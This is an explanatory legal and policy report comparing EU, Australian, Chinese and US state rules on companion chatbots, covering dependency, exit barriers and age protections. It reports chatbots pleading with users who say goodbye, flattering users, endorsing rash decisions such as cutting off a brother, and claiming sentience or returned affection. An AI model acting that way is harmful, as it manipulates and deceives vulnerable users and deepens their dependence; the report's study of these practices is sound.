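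A company could argue that the interface is the window and the text box, and that the model's words are the service itself. It could also argue that it did not design a sentence its model composed on the spot, but this is fairly weak, because the test in Article 10 is whether the effect is likely, and it does not appear to require intent. A company would also have trouble calling the behaviour an accident if it knew from its own tests that its model pleaded with users who were leaving.

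The prohibition covers interfaces that manipulate consumers or "otherwise" distort their economic behaviour. The word "otherwise" suggests that manipulation matters because of its economic effects. If so, courts would again face the question of whether staying on a service is a transactional decision. They might be more willing to treat it as an economic decision, because the Act is meant to turn much of the 2021 guidance into binding rules. The Commission could settle the question for farewells by adding emotional pressure on departing users to the blacklist. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects disputes over how far the Commission can use this power, because only the EU's legislature may decide the essential elements of a law.

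The argument is harder to apply to bad advice. When ChatGPT told users in April 2025 that their doubts and impulses were right, the problem was in its answers, which did not keep anyone from closing the app. If those answers counted as part of the interface, consumer law would cover almost everything a chatbot writes.

### What adults would gain

The KIDS Act would do little for adults. A company could limit memory and affection on children's accounts and leave adults' accounts unchanged. An adults-only companion chatbot with effective age checks would presumably fall outside Article 14. Adults might still benefit if a company found it simpler to train a single, less affectionate model for everyone.

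They would gain more from the Digital Fairness Act, especially if they were vulnerable for reasons the current directive does not list. The new test would include "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. The widower's bereavement could qualify, although it would not be enough under the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. A regulator could then consider how a chatbot's plea to stay affects recently bereaved people, not only the average user.

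The Act would also ban advertisements targeted with profiles built on sensitive data, such as health or sexuality. An app could not use a man's messages about his depression to target him with advertisements for supplements. But loneliness is not a category of sensitive data, so an app might still target him because he seemed lonely. The option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but according to the blog, the proposal omits it.

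| What the chatbot does | Directive in force | KIDS Act (minors only) | Digital Fairness Act (all consumers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleads with a user who says goodbye | Possibly banned, if staying is a transactional decision | Probably banned | Possibly banned, if the conversation is part of the interface |
| Sends affectionate messages every evening | Doubtful | Banned if likely to create dependency | Users could probably switch them off |
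| Uses memories of earlier conversations | Not covered, though the GDPR applies | Restricted by default, except for safety | Restricted only for some advertising and pricing |
| Endorses a rash personal decision | Not covered | Covered only as part of a simulated relationship | Probably not covered |

Users could also act on a breach themselves, because any breach of the Digital Fairness Act's new obligations would automatically be an unfair practice. They could then seek the remedies that consumer law already provides, such as compensation, but would still have to prove a loss. DSA Observatory (2026) complained in a May policy brief that the Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risks and manipulative interfaces give consumers no concrete rights against platforms.

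The Commission counts lost time as a harm to consumers, although English courts do not compensate it. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission, in its impact assessment, expects the measures to prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time. This figure covers all the practices in the proposal and does not separate out the time lost to chatbots.

### Support, criticism and industry's objections

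The consumer law scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, found significant advances in the Digital Fairness Act but questioned its scope, coherence and ability to protect people effectively. They left open whether it would protect consumers well when AI agents act on their behalf. The Act's provisions on agents cover assistants that shop and make contracts for people, so they would do more for someone whose agent chose a bad deal than for someone who depended on a companion chatbot.

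Technology companies had objected before the text appeared. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, describes the industry as united against the idea. Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing EU law already addressed these harms. Their objection has some force, since Esposito and Ferreira also read the current directive as banning addictive interfaces, and the Commission has brought cases over addictive design under the Digital Services Act.

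But a company can say that the law covers a harm and still deny that its own product breaks that law. TikTok has rejected the Commission's preliminary findings on addictive design. For companion apps, the claim that existing law is enough relies heavily on an untested reading of "transactional decision", and the Replika case did not address the product's design. Clearer rules would also help companies know what they may build.

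Duplication is a better objection. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, points out that the KIDS Act adds to an already dense set of laws, and that the Digital Fairness Act was expected to deal with many of the same design practices. A chatbot that sends a 15-year-old affectionate messages at midnight could raise questions under both proposals, the AI Act and the GDPR. A large developer can pay lawyers to work out which rule applies, but a parent with a complaint may not know which regulator to contact.

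The European Parliament and the member states can still change both proposals, and the Digital Fairness Act would apply only 12 months after it came into force. Until then, the proposals could make the existing directive harder to use, because a company accused of manipulative design could argue that the Commission would not have needed a new rule if the old one already banned the practice. The Commission could answer that lawmakers often write down what the law already means. That answer is plausible for a chatbot's pleas for the user to stay, which the 2021 guidance arguably covers, but much less so for the limits on a chatbot's memory and on simulated friendship, which have no clear counterpart in the directive.

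## Australia's industry code and its proposed limits on emotional intimacy

Australia applies an industry code to companion chatbots. The code covers restricted content, such as pornography and self-harm material. On 25 November 2026, Australia's Parliament passed a law to replace the code. The law creates a general "digital duty of care" and, through an amendment made in October, protects children from some chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy.

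### How the code works

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 lets industry associations draft codes for services in their industry. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, decides whether to register each draft and enforces the codes she registers. If a draft is not good enough, the Commissioner can write a binding standard instead.

The code for "designated internet services" took effect in March 2026. It applies to AI models and chatbots, as well as pornography sites and file hosts such as Dropbox. Fraser and colleagues explain that each provider must write an assessment of the risk that its service will produce or give access to restricted material. For chatbots, the restricted material is mainly sexually explicit content, self-harm material and instructions for violence.

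A high-risk service must check users' ages, control access and monitor whether the checks work. A medium-risk service can either check ages or use safeguards against harmful output, which it must regularly test and update. An app built for erotic role-play would presumably be high-risk. A companion app that mostly chats about school and films might be medium-risk, and could admit 12-year-olds without an age check if it had suitable safeguards.

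Providers must also handle complaints, refer some to eSafety, report every year and appoint trust and safety staff. Fraser and colleagues put the maximum penalty at A$49.9 million, while Cyber Daily's *AI giants face fines of $49.5m if tech isn't child-safe* (2026) gives A$49.5 million.

Sites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, must also require their customers to follow Australian law and the code, enforce those terms, take complaints and report to eSafety. Fraser and colleagues read "customers" as including both developers who supply models and those who build apps with them. This could help eSafety deal with a small company abroad that builds an explicit companion app on someone else's model and ignores the regulator's letters. Hugging Face could close the company's account, but it could not recall a model the company had already downloaded.

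### Why a clinging chatbot could comply

Suppose a companion app tells a 13-year-old every evening that it missed her, agrees with whatever she says about her friends and objects when she wants to go to bed. The company assesses the risk of restricted content as medium, installs effective filters, tests them and files its annual report. The company would apparently comply fully with the code, because the conversations don't involve sex, violence or self-harm.

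Cyber Daily reports that Commissioner Inman Grant is concerned about emotional dependency and believes AI companions are "developed with emotional manipulation in mind". But in a statement quoted in *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, she said the codes were meant to protect children from content that they "certainly cannot 'unsee'". That description fits exposure to violent images much better than it fits months of flattery from a chatbot.

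The required risk assessments might help address dependency. They must take account of design features, and the code allows for further guidance on how to carry them out. Fraser and colleagues suggest that eSafety could use this guidance to steer companies towards relational measures. This may be optimistic, because the assessments are about restricted content, and a company could object that guidance on assessing that risk cannot create a duty to prevent dependency.

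eSafety's best-known action on companion chatbots came before the code took effect. In October 2025, it issued legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, requiring them to explain how they protected children from harms including sexually explicit conversations, suicidal ideation and self-harm. Its report on their answers found that the companies were failing to protect children. These notices demanded information and did not penalise anyone. eSafety does not appear to have announced a fine against a chatbot company under the code by early December 2026.

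### How the code compares with other rules

Fraser and colleagues considered the Australian approach the most balanced of the four regimes they compared, because industry contributes technical knowledge and a regulator can still enforce the resulting code.

| Rules | What the authors praise | What they criticise | Measures aimed at the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian code | Binding duties, strong reporting and complaints rules, coverage of model distributors | Focus on content, risk of box-ticking and of the regulator growing too close to industry | Few, though guidance could add some |
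| New York and California laws | Democratic legitimacy, clear duties, a right for injured users to sue | Narrow content rules, reliance on costly lawsuits | Mainly reminders that the chatbot is not human |
| OpenAI's policies | Attention to users' distress and emotional reliance as well as to content | No outside enforcement and little transparency | Moving distressed users to a less emotive model, or alerting parents |

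OpenAI's policies go furthest on relationships. They require ChatGPT to respect users' real-world relationships and not to affirm ungrounded beliefs, which addresses some sycophancy directly. OpenAI has also proposed involving the emergency services if a child is in acute distress and the parents cannot intervene, but it admits that distress is difficult to detect reliably. Fraser and colleagues suspect mixed motives, because OpenAI strengthened its safeguards while restoring the warmer features that users had missed. The safeguards could make it easier to defend a product designed to keep people engaged.

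The comparison is a good guide to what each set of rules requires, but it did not measure whether any of them reduced harm. One of the three authors has an honorary advisory role with eSafety, which the paper discloses. Its praise for the Australian model therefore calls for some caution, although it also criticises the code.

### The case for a general duty

Fraser and colleagues would want more than better relational measures. They argue that companies profit from long, intimate conversations while users, families and public services deal with any distress that results. Banning certain outputs does not change that incentive.

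Their proposed duty of care would therefore require companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. The second requirement is much more demanding. A company might meet the first by responding well to crises, but the second would also require it to consider whether another hour of conversation at 1am was good for a lonely user. Companies would still have to follow specific rules, but doing so would not by itself prove that they had met the duty.

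But it is hard to say who should decide what a user's best interests are. A widower might reasonably think that an hour with his companion chatbot is better than lying awake in bed. A company that overruled him for his own good would gain more of the power over his life that the paper is meant to constrain.

### What the digital duty of care covers

The Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* says the duty requires services "to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable online harms". This requirement is close to the first half of what Fraser and colleagues want. The government published a draft on 8 September 2026, consulted on it for two weeks and introduced a bill in October. AsiaOne's *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that the bill passed the Senate 36 to 23, after a deal with the Greens, and the House of Representatives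 97 to 43.

The law covers AI chatbots as well as social media, games and apps, so it does not exclude private conversations in the way the UK's Online Safety Act can. It is unclear which harms count.

Services must take appropriate action to ensure "a safe online environment". The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) said in its analysis of the September draft that this obligation could conceivably extend to any type of risk. However, the draft framed a safe environment narrowly, as protection from harmful content and conduct. UTS was mainly concerned about risks to democracy and fundamental rights, but the same framing would make it hard to apply the duty to ordinary flattery. Australia seems to have adopted a general duty in name while keeping much of the list-based approach that Fraser and colleagues criticise.

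For adults, the duty covers "seriously harmful" material and conduct. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) gives threats of violence and rape as examples. ChatGPT's advice to the woman who asked about her brother in April 2025 did not resemble these examples, so the duty probably would not have protected her.

Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that companies must include "addictive tools" in annual risk assessments and let users opt out of addictive features. These rules should help adults as well as children, but legislators seem to have had social media in mind. Sinha's *Australia's draft digital duty-of-care law targets social-media algorithms* (2026) reports that the September draft targeted features such as recommender systems and endless feeds. A companion app has no feed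 to switch off, though its unprompted evening messages might count as an addictive feature. The question at the end of every reply would be harder to separate from the service itself.

### Penalties and the right to sue

The government had proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million. Information Age reports that, after the deal with the Greens, the maximum is A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue. The 5% figure exceeds A$109 million only for companies with revenue above about A$2.2 billion, so the change matters for OpenAI but probably not for a small companion app.

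The Greens also secured a right for users to sue. *Digital duty of care laws* (Taylor, 2026) reports that this could give users a clearer route to compensation for recognised psychological harm associated with addictive features or harmful content. The word "recognised" suggests that spending too many evenings on a chatbot or feeling vaguely dependent on it would not be enough. A user would also have to show that the company had breached its duty, so a claim over flattery could fail for the same reason as a case brought by eSafety.

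Evidence may be easier to obtain than before. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists data access schemes and "sock puppet identities" among the bill's provisions. A sock puppet is an invented user, like the fictional children in Ofcom's social media research. The data access schemes could be more useful for gathering evidence of dependency, because an invented user cannot become dependent.

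Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm's note on the September draft of the law, says that the new regime will also replace the existing industry codes and standards. Unless the new rules include an equivalent, eSafety could lose the specific duties the code places on sites that distribute models.

### The amendment on emotional intimacy

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, proposed the rule on emotional intimacy as a late amendment, and the government supported it. The House of Representatives passed the amended bill on 28 October. The changes the Greens announced in November concerned penalties and the right to sue, so it appears that the rule is in the final law.

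Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that Parliament's amendment extends the bill's definition of harmful material and conduct. The definition, which otherwise consists largely of harmful content, now includes chatbots "designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships". Online services must protect children from these chatbots, so a company that fails to do so could face the same penalties as one that fails to protect children from other harmful material.

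Children can still use AI chatbots, and adults can still have companions that simulate intimacy. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* described the limits more broadly, as a ban on chatbots that seek intimacy with their users. Campaigners had considered stricter rules for children. Kate Chaney's *Push to include AI chatbots in Australia's under-16 social media ban* (2026) describes a June campaign to broaden the protections, in which Chaney argued for acting early instead of "mopping up the damage in 15 years time".

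The app that misses a 13-year-old every evening and objects to her bedtime could now be in trouble. But a company might have several defences, depending on how courts interpret the rule:

- It could say that it designed the app to entertain, and that the model picked up its clingy manner in training. The EU's proposed KIDS Act avoids this argument by asking whether a feature is *likely* to create dependency. An Australian court might reach a similar result by looking at how the app works instead of what its developers intended.
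- It could accept that the app simulates intimacy but deny that it encourages dependence. An instruction to express sadness whenever a user leaves would be strong evidence against the company.
- It could point out that the app sometimes tells children to see their friends, and so does not take the place of human relationships. A regulator would have to decide whether an occasional suggestion outweighed a nightly plea to stay.

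"Emotional intimacy" has no obvious boundary. A chatbot that says "I love you" simulates it, but asking a child how she is feeling because it remembers that her dog has died may only be ordinary kindness. The reference to dependence should keep most kindness of this sort outside the limits.

The amendment covers sycophancy only where it forms part of such a relationship. In the article about Chaney's campaign, Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne warned that companions tend to agree with users and encourage them as conversations become "more and more delusional". The amendment might cover a devoted companion that did this to a child, but probably not a homework assistant that praised every essay or a companion that encouraged an adult's delusions.

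### The argument about censorship

Opponents objected to the wider law mainly on free speech grounds. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "a blank check for political censorship". The Liberal Party of Australia objected in *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* that the September draft had inadequate safeguards for journalism and gave the communications minister too much power. The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that vaguely defined harms and penalties of up to 5% of revenue would push platforms to censor lawful speech.

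Supporters replied that the law regulates companies' products. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it gives technology platforms the responsibility for making the online environment safer, and the Greens' Sarah Hanson-Young compared it with the rules for food producers and toy manufacturers. The Senate committee's report lists public interest, religious and public health material as "excluded material", which should address part of the concern about journalism and political debate.

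The fear of political censorship has little to do with the chatbot amendment. Stopping a chatbot from telling a child that it will be lonely without her doesn't prevent anyone from expressing a political opinion. The objection about vague wording is stronger. A company unsure what counts as intimacy might remove every affectionate character from teenagers' accounts, including some that helped shy children practise difficult conversations. If eSafety published examples of what is and isn't allowed, this risk would fall, but the duty would become more like the fixed list of rules that Fraser and colleagues wanted to move beyond.

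Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the law if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election. If the new regime has replaced the industry codes by then, repeal alone could leave chatbots subject to neither.

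## China's rules on human-like AI services

China's rules on companion chatbots protect adults as well as children, whereas Australia's limits on emotional intimacy protect only children. The Chinese rules also forbid companies to "excessively cater to users", which comes closer to naming sycophancy than any British, EU or Australian law. They are called the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, and they are binding despite the word "interim". The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published a draft on 27 December 2025 and issued the final version with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert records that the rules took effect on 15 July.

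### Companions and general assistants

The December draft applied to any public service in China that simulated a human personality and interacted emotionally with users. Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, pointed out that this might cover only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version is narrower. Article 2, in a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), requires the emotional interaction to be "sustained". It also excludes customer service, factual question-answering, work assistants, education and research, unless they involve sustained emotional interaction.

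Under that condition, a general assistant is not exempt just because most people use it for work. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years. She asks it about the weather and what to wear, and thanks it for the answer. These are factual questions, so the Measures probably don't apply. They might apply if she started telling the speaker how lonely she was, and it remembered what she said and consoled her every evening.

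In Southern Metropolis Daily's *The Changing Business of Anthropomorphic Interaction* (2026, title translated from Chinese), Zhang Linghan similarly said that a work tool would break the rules if it quietly added emotional memory and began to act as a companion. Zhang heads an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law.

The companies behind three leading assistants avoided the problem by removing custom characters, which Chinese companies call "agents". Tencent removed them from Yuanbao on 30 June, and ByteDance and Alibaba removed them from Doubao and Qwen on 15 July. According to Zhang, users had created so many characters that the companies could not easily check each one, so they closed the feature to be safe. The assistants are still available. It remains unclear whether the Measures cover Doubao when a user confides in it every night without a custom character.

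### The bans on flattery and manipulation

The fifth item in Article 8's list of prohibitions for providers covers excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. The punctuation of the Chinese text, reproduced in Economic Information Daily (2026), suggests that either flattery or inducing dependence breaks the rule if it damages the user's relationships. City-Yuwa's translation is narrower, covering only flattery that both causes dependence and damages relationships. On both readings, a chatbot can praise a student's bad essay without breaking this rule, as long as the praise doesn't damage the student's relationships.

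The sixth item bans using emotional manipulation or similar methods to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. The ban is not limited to purchases and, unlike the EU's AI Act, does not require the harm to be significant. But a regulator would have to show which right or interest was harmed.

Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. A provider can breach this rule even if no user is harmed, and an instruction to keep lonely people talking would be strong evidence of a breach. But a company that had only trained its model to increase engagement could reply that it wanted a popular product and that dependence was a side effect.

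### Reminders, crises and vulnerable users

The Measures also contain general principles. They promise tolerant and prudent regulation, for example, and encourage companies to develop companions for older people. These create no duties for a chatbot provider. The main binding duties towards users are more specific:

| Situation | What the provider must do | What the duty leaves open |
|---|---|---|
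| Ordinary use | Make clear that the user is talking to AI | Many users know this already |
| Signs of excessive dependence | Repeat the message prominently, for example in a pop-up | What counts as excessive |
| Every two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to watch the time | The user can carry on |
| Extreme emotions | Reply calmingly and encourage the user to seek help | What counts as extreme |
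| Clear danger to life, or major financial loss | Intervene, and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Whether a member of staff must take part |
| User under 18 | Offer no virtual relatives or partners, and provide a minors' mode with optional time limits | How to identify minors reliably |
| User under 14 | Also get a parent's or guardian's consent for any other companion service | How to confirm that the consent is genuine |
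| Older user | Give guidance and prominent risk warnings, and respond promptly to requests for help | Almost everything about how to do it |

The final crisis rule is weaker than the draft version, which would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide. The final rule requires help for the user and a call to the user's contact, but an automated system might be able to arrange both.

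Adults do get some protection from dependency itself. The ban on making it a goal covers users of every age, and companies must respond to signs of dependence before anyone proves harm. But the required response is only a reminder that the chatbot is AI, which Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest would achieve little. If a man talks to his virtual girlfriend from 9pm until 3am, the app must send him about three messages about the time, but no rule requires it to make him take a break.

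### A farewell and a flattering update

Article 19 covers how users leave a chat more directly than any of the laws discussed so far. Providers must offer an easy way to exit. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and must not obstruct the user by continuing the interaction. A reply such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" would apparently break this rule, even if it didn't make the user feel guilty or stay longer. So would "I want to say one more thing", the milder tactic that worked best in De Freitas's experiments.

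The company could best argue that "goodnight" is conversation, not a request to close the service. A narrow reading of "keyword" would support this and leave most farewells outside the rule. The broader reading seems more sensible, because the text lists typed words and voice commands as ways of leaving, and people rarely use formal commands to end a chat with a companion. If a user's goodbye sounded suicidal, the duty to intervene in a crisis would probably take priority.

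The GPT-4o update is a harder case. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so suppose that a Chinese company had released the same update to its own assistant. The woman who asked whether to stop speaking to her brother would probably have no protection if that was her only personal question, because one exchange is not sustained emotional interaction. If she had confided in the assistant for months, the fifth item of Article 8 would fit her case unusually well, because the assistant's excessive agreement would have contributed to the loss of a real relationship. On the narrower reading, a regulator would also have to show that she had become dependent.

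The company might not have caught the problem before release. A provider must assess safety and report to the provincial regulator when it launches a service or adds functions, when new technology changes the service significantly, or when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The subjects listed for assessment include crisis handling, complaints, users' ages and how long they use the service, but not flattery. However, Article 10 requires providers to monitor a running service and promptly correct systematic errors, and accidental sycophancy fits that description fairly well.

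### Enforcement since July

If another law covers a breach, that law's penalties apply. Otherwise, regulators can issue a warning, order changes and suspend new registrations. If a company refuses or the breach is serious, they can close the service and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan, roughly US$30,000, if the breach has harmed someone's life or health. An order to close the Doubao chatbot would hurt ByteDance far more than a fine of that size.

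Most of the known enforcement concerns sexual content. Southern Metropolis Daily tested several companion apps in April and May and found that users could skip the teenagers' mode with one tap. Before the Measures took effect, officials in Hangzhou then had one of the apps, EchoMe, withdrawn from sale. Another app added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters after 15 July, including a 16-year-old girl. A commentator told the newspaper that Shanghai's regulator had removed 14,000 agents that broke the rules.

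The CAC began a four-month child protection campaign in July. Its targets include AI characters that produce suggestive content, as Peng (2026) reports in *AI Companion Investigation, Continued*. In September, the CAC announced the results of a separate campaign in a bulletin on the misuse of AI applications (2026). It had removed more than 5.6 million items and acted against some 49,000 accounts and over 2,400 websites and apps. Most of the examples were fake news, impersonation and violent or vulgar videos, but one group involved AI agents that produced obscenity and other material harmful to minors. The CAC gave no separate figures for the Measures. By early December 2026, no regulator appears to have announced a penalty for flattery, encouraging dependency or making it hard for users to leave.

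The Measures have nevertheless had a large effect on adults through the companies' own decisions. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Another woman had used Doubao to recreate the voice and personality of her boyfriend, who died in a car accident in June. The closure notice came four days after she finished, and she told China Newsweek (2026) that it felt like losing him again.

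A provider has to announce a closure in advance if it can, but the Measures set no minimum period. Doubao gave 12 days' notice and kept the data available until October. The Measures also do not require a company to help dependent users through the loss, although these are the people the rules are supposed to protect. Some users tried to rebuild their AI partners in other apps by uploading old conversations. ByteDance directed people to another of its own apps, which specialises in AI characters, so some users may have shifted their dependency to a different app.

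### The case for the rules

A CAC official quoted in Beijing News' *Farewell to "Cyber Lovers"?* (2026) said that human-like services had great potential in culture, childcare and company for older people, but also posed risks to children's health, information security, users' lives and ethics. State media have emphasised the risk that users will withdraw from other people. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors. Over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people, though this does not show that AI caused the preference.

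Chen Liang, a law professor quoted by Economic Information Daily, argues that the rules will also push companies away from competing on maximum immersion and user retention and towards healthier products with clear limits. This is a good argument for regulating design, since if only one company makes its companion less clingy, it may lose users to a rival. The argument depends on regulators checking for clinginess as well as pornography.

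Some Chinese users suspect another motive for the rules. Song Wenxin, a designer in Chengdu, told the Associated Press that the government bans apps that distract women from having children. The official explanations do not mention the birth rate, and many governments consider the threat of harm to children reason enough to regulate. *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* (Zhang, 2026) argues that policymakers should also find ways to support people who turn to chatbots for comfort.

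### Vague terms, private conversations and political control

The greatest difficulty, according to Zhang Linghan, is that companies have no measurable standard for when a chatbot is "inducing addiction" or when a user's distress calls for human help. A cautious company may therefore interrupt harmless conversations or remove a whole feature, as Doubao and Qwen did.

Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*, add that the Measures do not make clear which companies are responsible and identify vulnerable people too crudely. They propose separating the duties of direct and indirect providers and taking users' mental condition into account. The second change would help a recently bereaved 40-year-old, who gets none of the special protections for children and older people, but it would also require the company to know more about her state of mind.

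The Measures create a privacy problem. The draft would have made providers monitor users' emotional states and levels of addiction, according to The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction*. The final version drops that explicit duty and requires companies to protect privacy while they look for risks. But a company cannot respond to signs of dependence without analysing conversations, and it must also collect users' ages and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. If an adult confides suicidal thoughts to a chatbot because she cannot tell her family, the company may call her family.

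In return, users have the right to copy and delete their chat histories. A company generally needs a user's separate consent before it trains a model on sensitive conversations. It also needs consent to pass conversations to anyone else, unless the law provides otherwise. That exception could allow the state to obtain conversations without the user's consent.

Article 8 prohibits flattery, but also content that incites subversion, promotes "historical nihilism" (the official term for unwelcome accounts of the Communist Party's past) or conflicts with core socialist values. Training data must conform to those values too. A companion chatbot that sympathised with a user's anger at the government could therefore get its provider into trouble over politics before anyone considered whether it was too agreeable. The systems that companies build to detect despair could also be used to detect political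 dissent. Another country could copy the rule on leaving a conversation without adopting the political controls or monitoring users, because checking compliance requires only a test account.

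## The companion chatbot laws of New York and California

New York and California enacted the first American laws on companion chatbots in 2025. These laws mostly require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and to prepare for users who mention suicide. Unlike China's rules, they do not require companion apps to let users leave when they ask to. In autumn 2026 both states added much stricter rules for children, including limits on flattery.

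### What the 2025 laws require

New York passed its law, which protects users of every age, in May 2025 as part of the state budget, and it took effect in November. According to the text of *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, a company may offer an AI companion only if it makes reasonable efforts to detect users' suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers those users to a crisis service.

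California's law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect after New York's, on 1 January 2026. It gives children more protection than New York's law but requires less disclosure to adults.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Product covered | A system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | A chatbot capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship |
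| Notice that the chatbot is not human | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | For adults, only if a reasonable person would be misled; for known minors, always |
| Reminder to take a break | None | Every three hours, for known minors |
| Suicide and self-harm | Detect it and refer the user to a crisis service | Prevent harmful replies, refer the user and publish the protocol |
| Sexual material | No rule | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |
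| Reporting | None | Yearly figures on crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

New York's law gives only the attorney general the power to bring a case, although Fraser and colleagues say that both that law and California's SB 243 let injured users sue. A New Yorker whose companion chatbot never showed the required notices could complain to the attorney general, or perhaps cite the breach in a negligence claim. A Californian could sue under SB 243 itself, but would have to show that the breach injured them.

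Breaches of the notice rules should be easy to prove, because an investigator can keep a conversation going for three hours and see whether the notice appears.

### Whether the laws cover ChatGPT

Both laws exclude chatbots that people use for work. California excludes a bot "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity and technical assistance, while New York excludes a system "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance.

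Suppose a man uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets during the day and talks to it about his divorce every night. California's exclusion would not cover ChatGPT, because he and many others do not use it only for work. ChatGPT would still have to meet the general definition, and it probably does, because it can remember earlier conversations and respond warmly to personal problems. *California companion chatbot bill*, by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, notes that SB 243 may affect chatbots not designed for purely social use.

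In New York, OpenAI could concede that the man confides in ChatGPT but argue that it designs and markets the product mainly for work. The attorney general might reply that OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to be empathetic and engaging. But the state would still have to show that ChatGPT met all three parts of New York's definition: it remembers earlier interactions to personalise new ones, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could perhaps escape the law by removing the unprompted questions, even if its users remained just as attached to the chatbot.

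It is also uncertain whether California's law covers mainstream chatbots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services cites concerns that the law's long list of exemptions could exclude them. However, California's legislature kept the same definition of a companion chatbot in a 2026 law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT, so it would be odd if that law did not cover ChatGPT.

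### What California removed from SB 243

According to an official summary from September 2025, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), the bill sought to address "emotional manipulation risks". The bill's earlier drafts fitted that aim better because they would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the service more.

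Unpredictable rewards help keep gamblers at slot machines. According to Virginia's report, a chatbot's varied replies may work similarly, and companies can strengthen the effect with points, daily streaks or new clothes for an avatar. The final version of SB 243 mentions none of these techniques. The legislature also added exemptions for some smart speakers and video game characters at the industry's request, and many advocacy groups withdrew their support.

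The ban on encouraging use would have been hard to apply. A language-tutoring chatbot that suggested ten minutes of practice a day would have been encouraging use, but most of its users would have welcomed the suggestion. The legislature could have narrowed the rule to cover pleas to stay or random rewards, but it removed the provision entirely.

The two 2025 laws therefore do very little about sycophancy, manipulation or addictive design. In either state, ChatGPT could have told the woman who asked about her brother to stop speaking to him, and a companion app could tell a widower "Please don't leave, I need you!" Neither reply would break the rules on disclosure or suicide. California requires break reminders, but only for known minors, and New York's notices do not mention breaks.

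### Whether reminders work

Most users know that a chatbot is not human, but some become attached to it anyway. Fraser and colleagues review research that suggests this happens partly because conversation tends to trigger social responses automatically. People also form strong bonds by letter and telephone, so they do not need to see someone to become attached.

Fraser and colleagues also mention a theory that human-like cues can prompt people to reflect on what they are talking to. A well-timed notice might encourage that reflection. Cheng and colleagues' discouraging result on AI labels does not rule this out, because they did not test a message that interrupts a long conversation. A suggestion to take a break might work better than a statement about what the chatbot is.

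Users may also have good reason to doubt the notice, because the chatbot can contradict it. Virginia's report describes a study of more than 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had caused them severe psychological harm. The chatbots contributed to the harm partly by claiming to be sentient and to return the users' affection. These 19 people are not typical users, but a reminder should help people like them. A notice every three hours would appear among hundreds of messages that implied the opposite, and neither of the 2025 laws forbids a chatbot to claim that it is human.

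The interval is also so long that a boy who talked to a companion for two and a half hours every night would never see California's break reminder. Companies could test shorter intervals by randomly assigning different ones to users and measuring how long people kept chatting, but neither law requires this.

### Virginia's case for treating all chatbots alike

Virginia's legislature sent two chatbot bills for study in 2026 instead of passing them. The resulting report argues that lawmakers should not distinguish companion chatbots from general ones, because both use the same kind of model and share many design features. It lists sycophancy, follow-up questions and obstacles to leaving among the features associated with harm.

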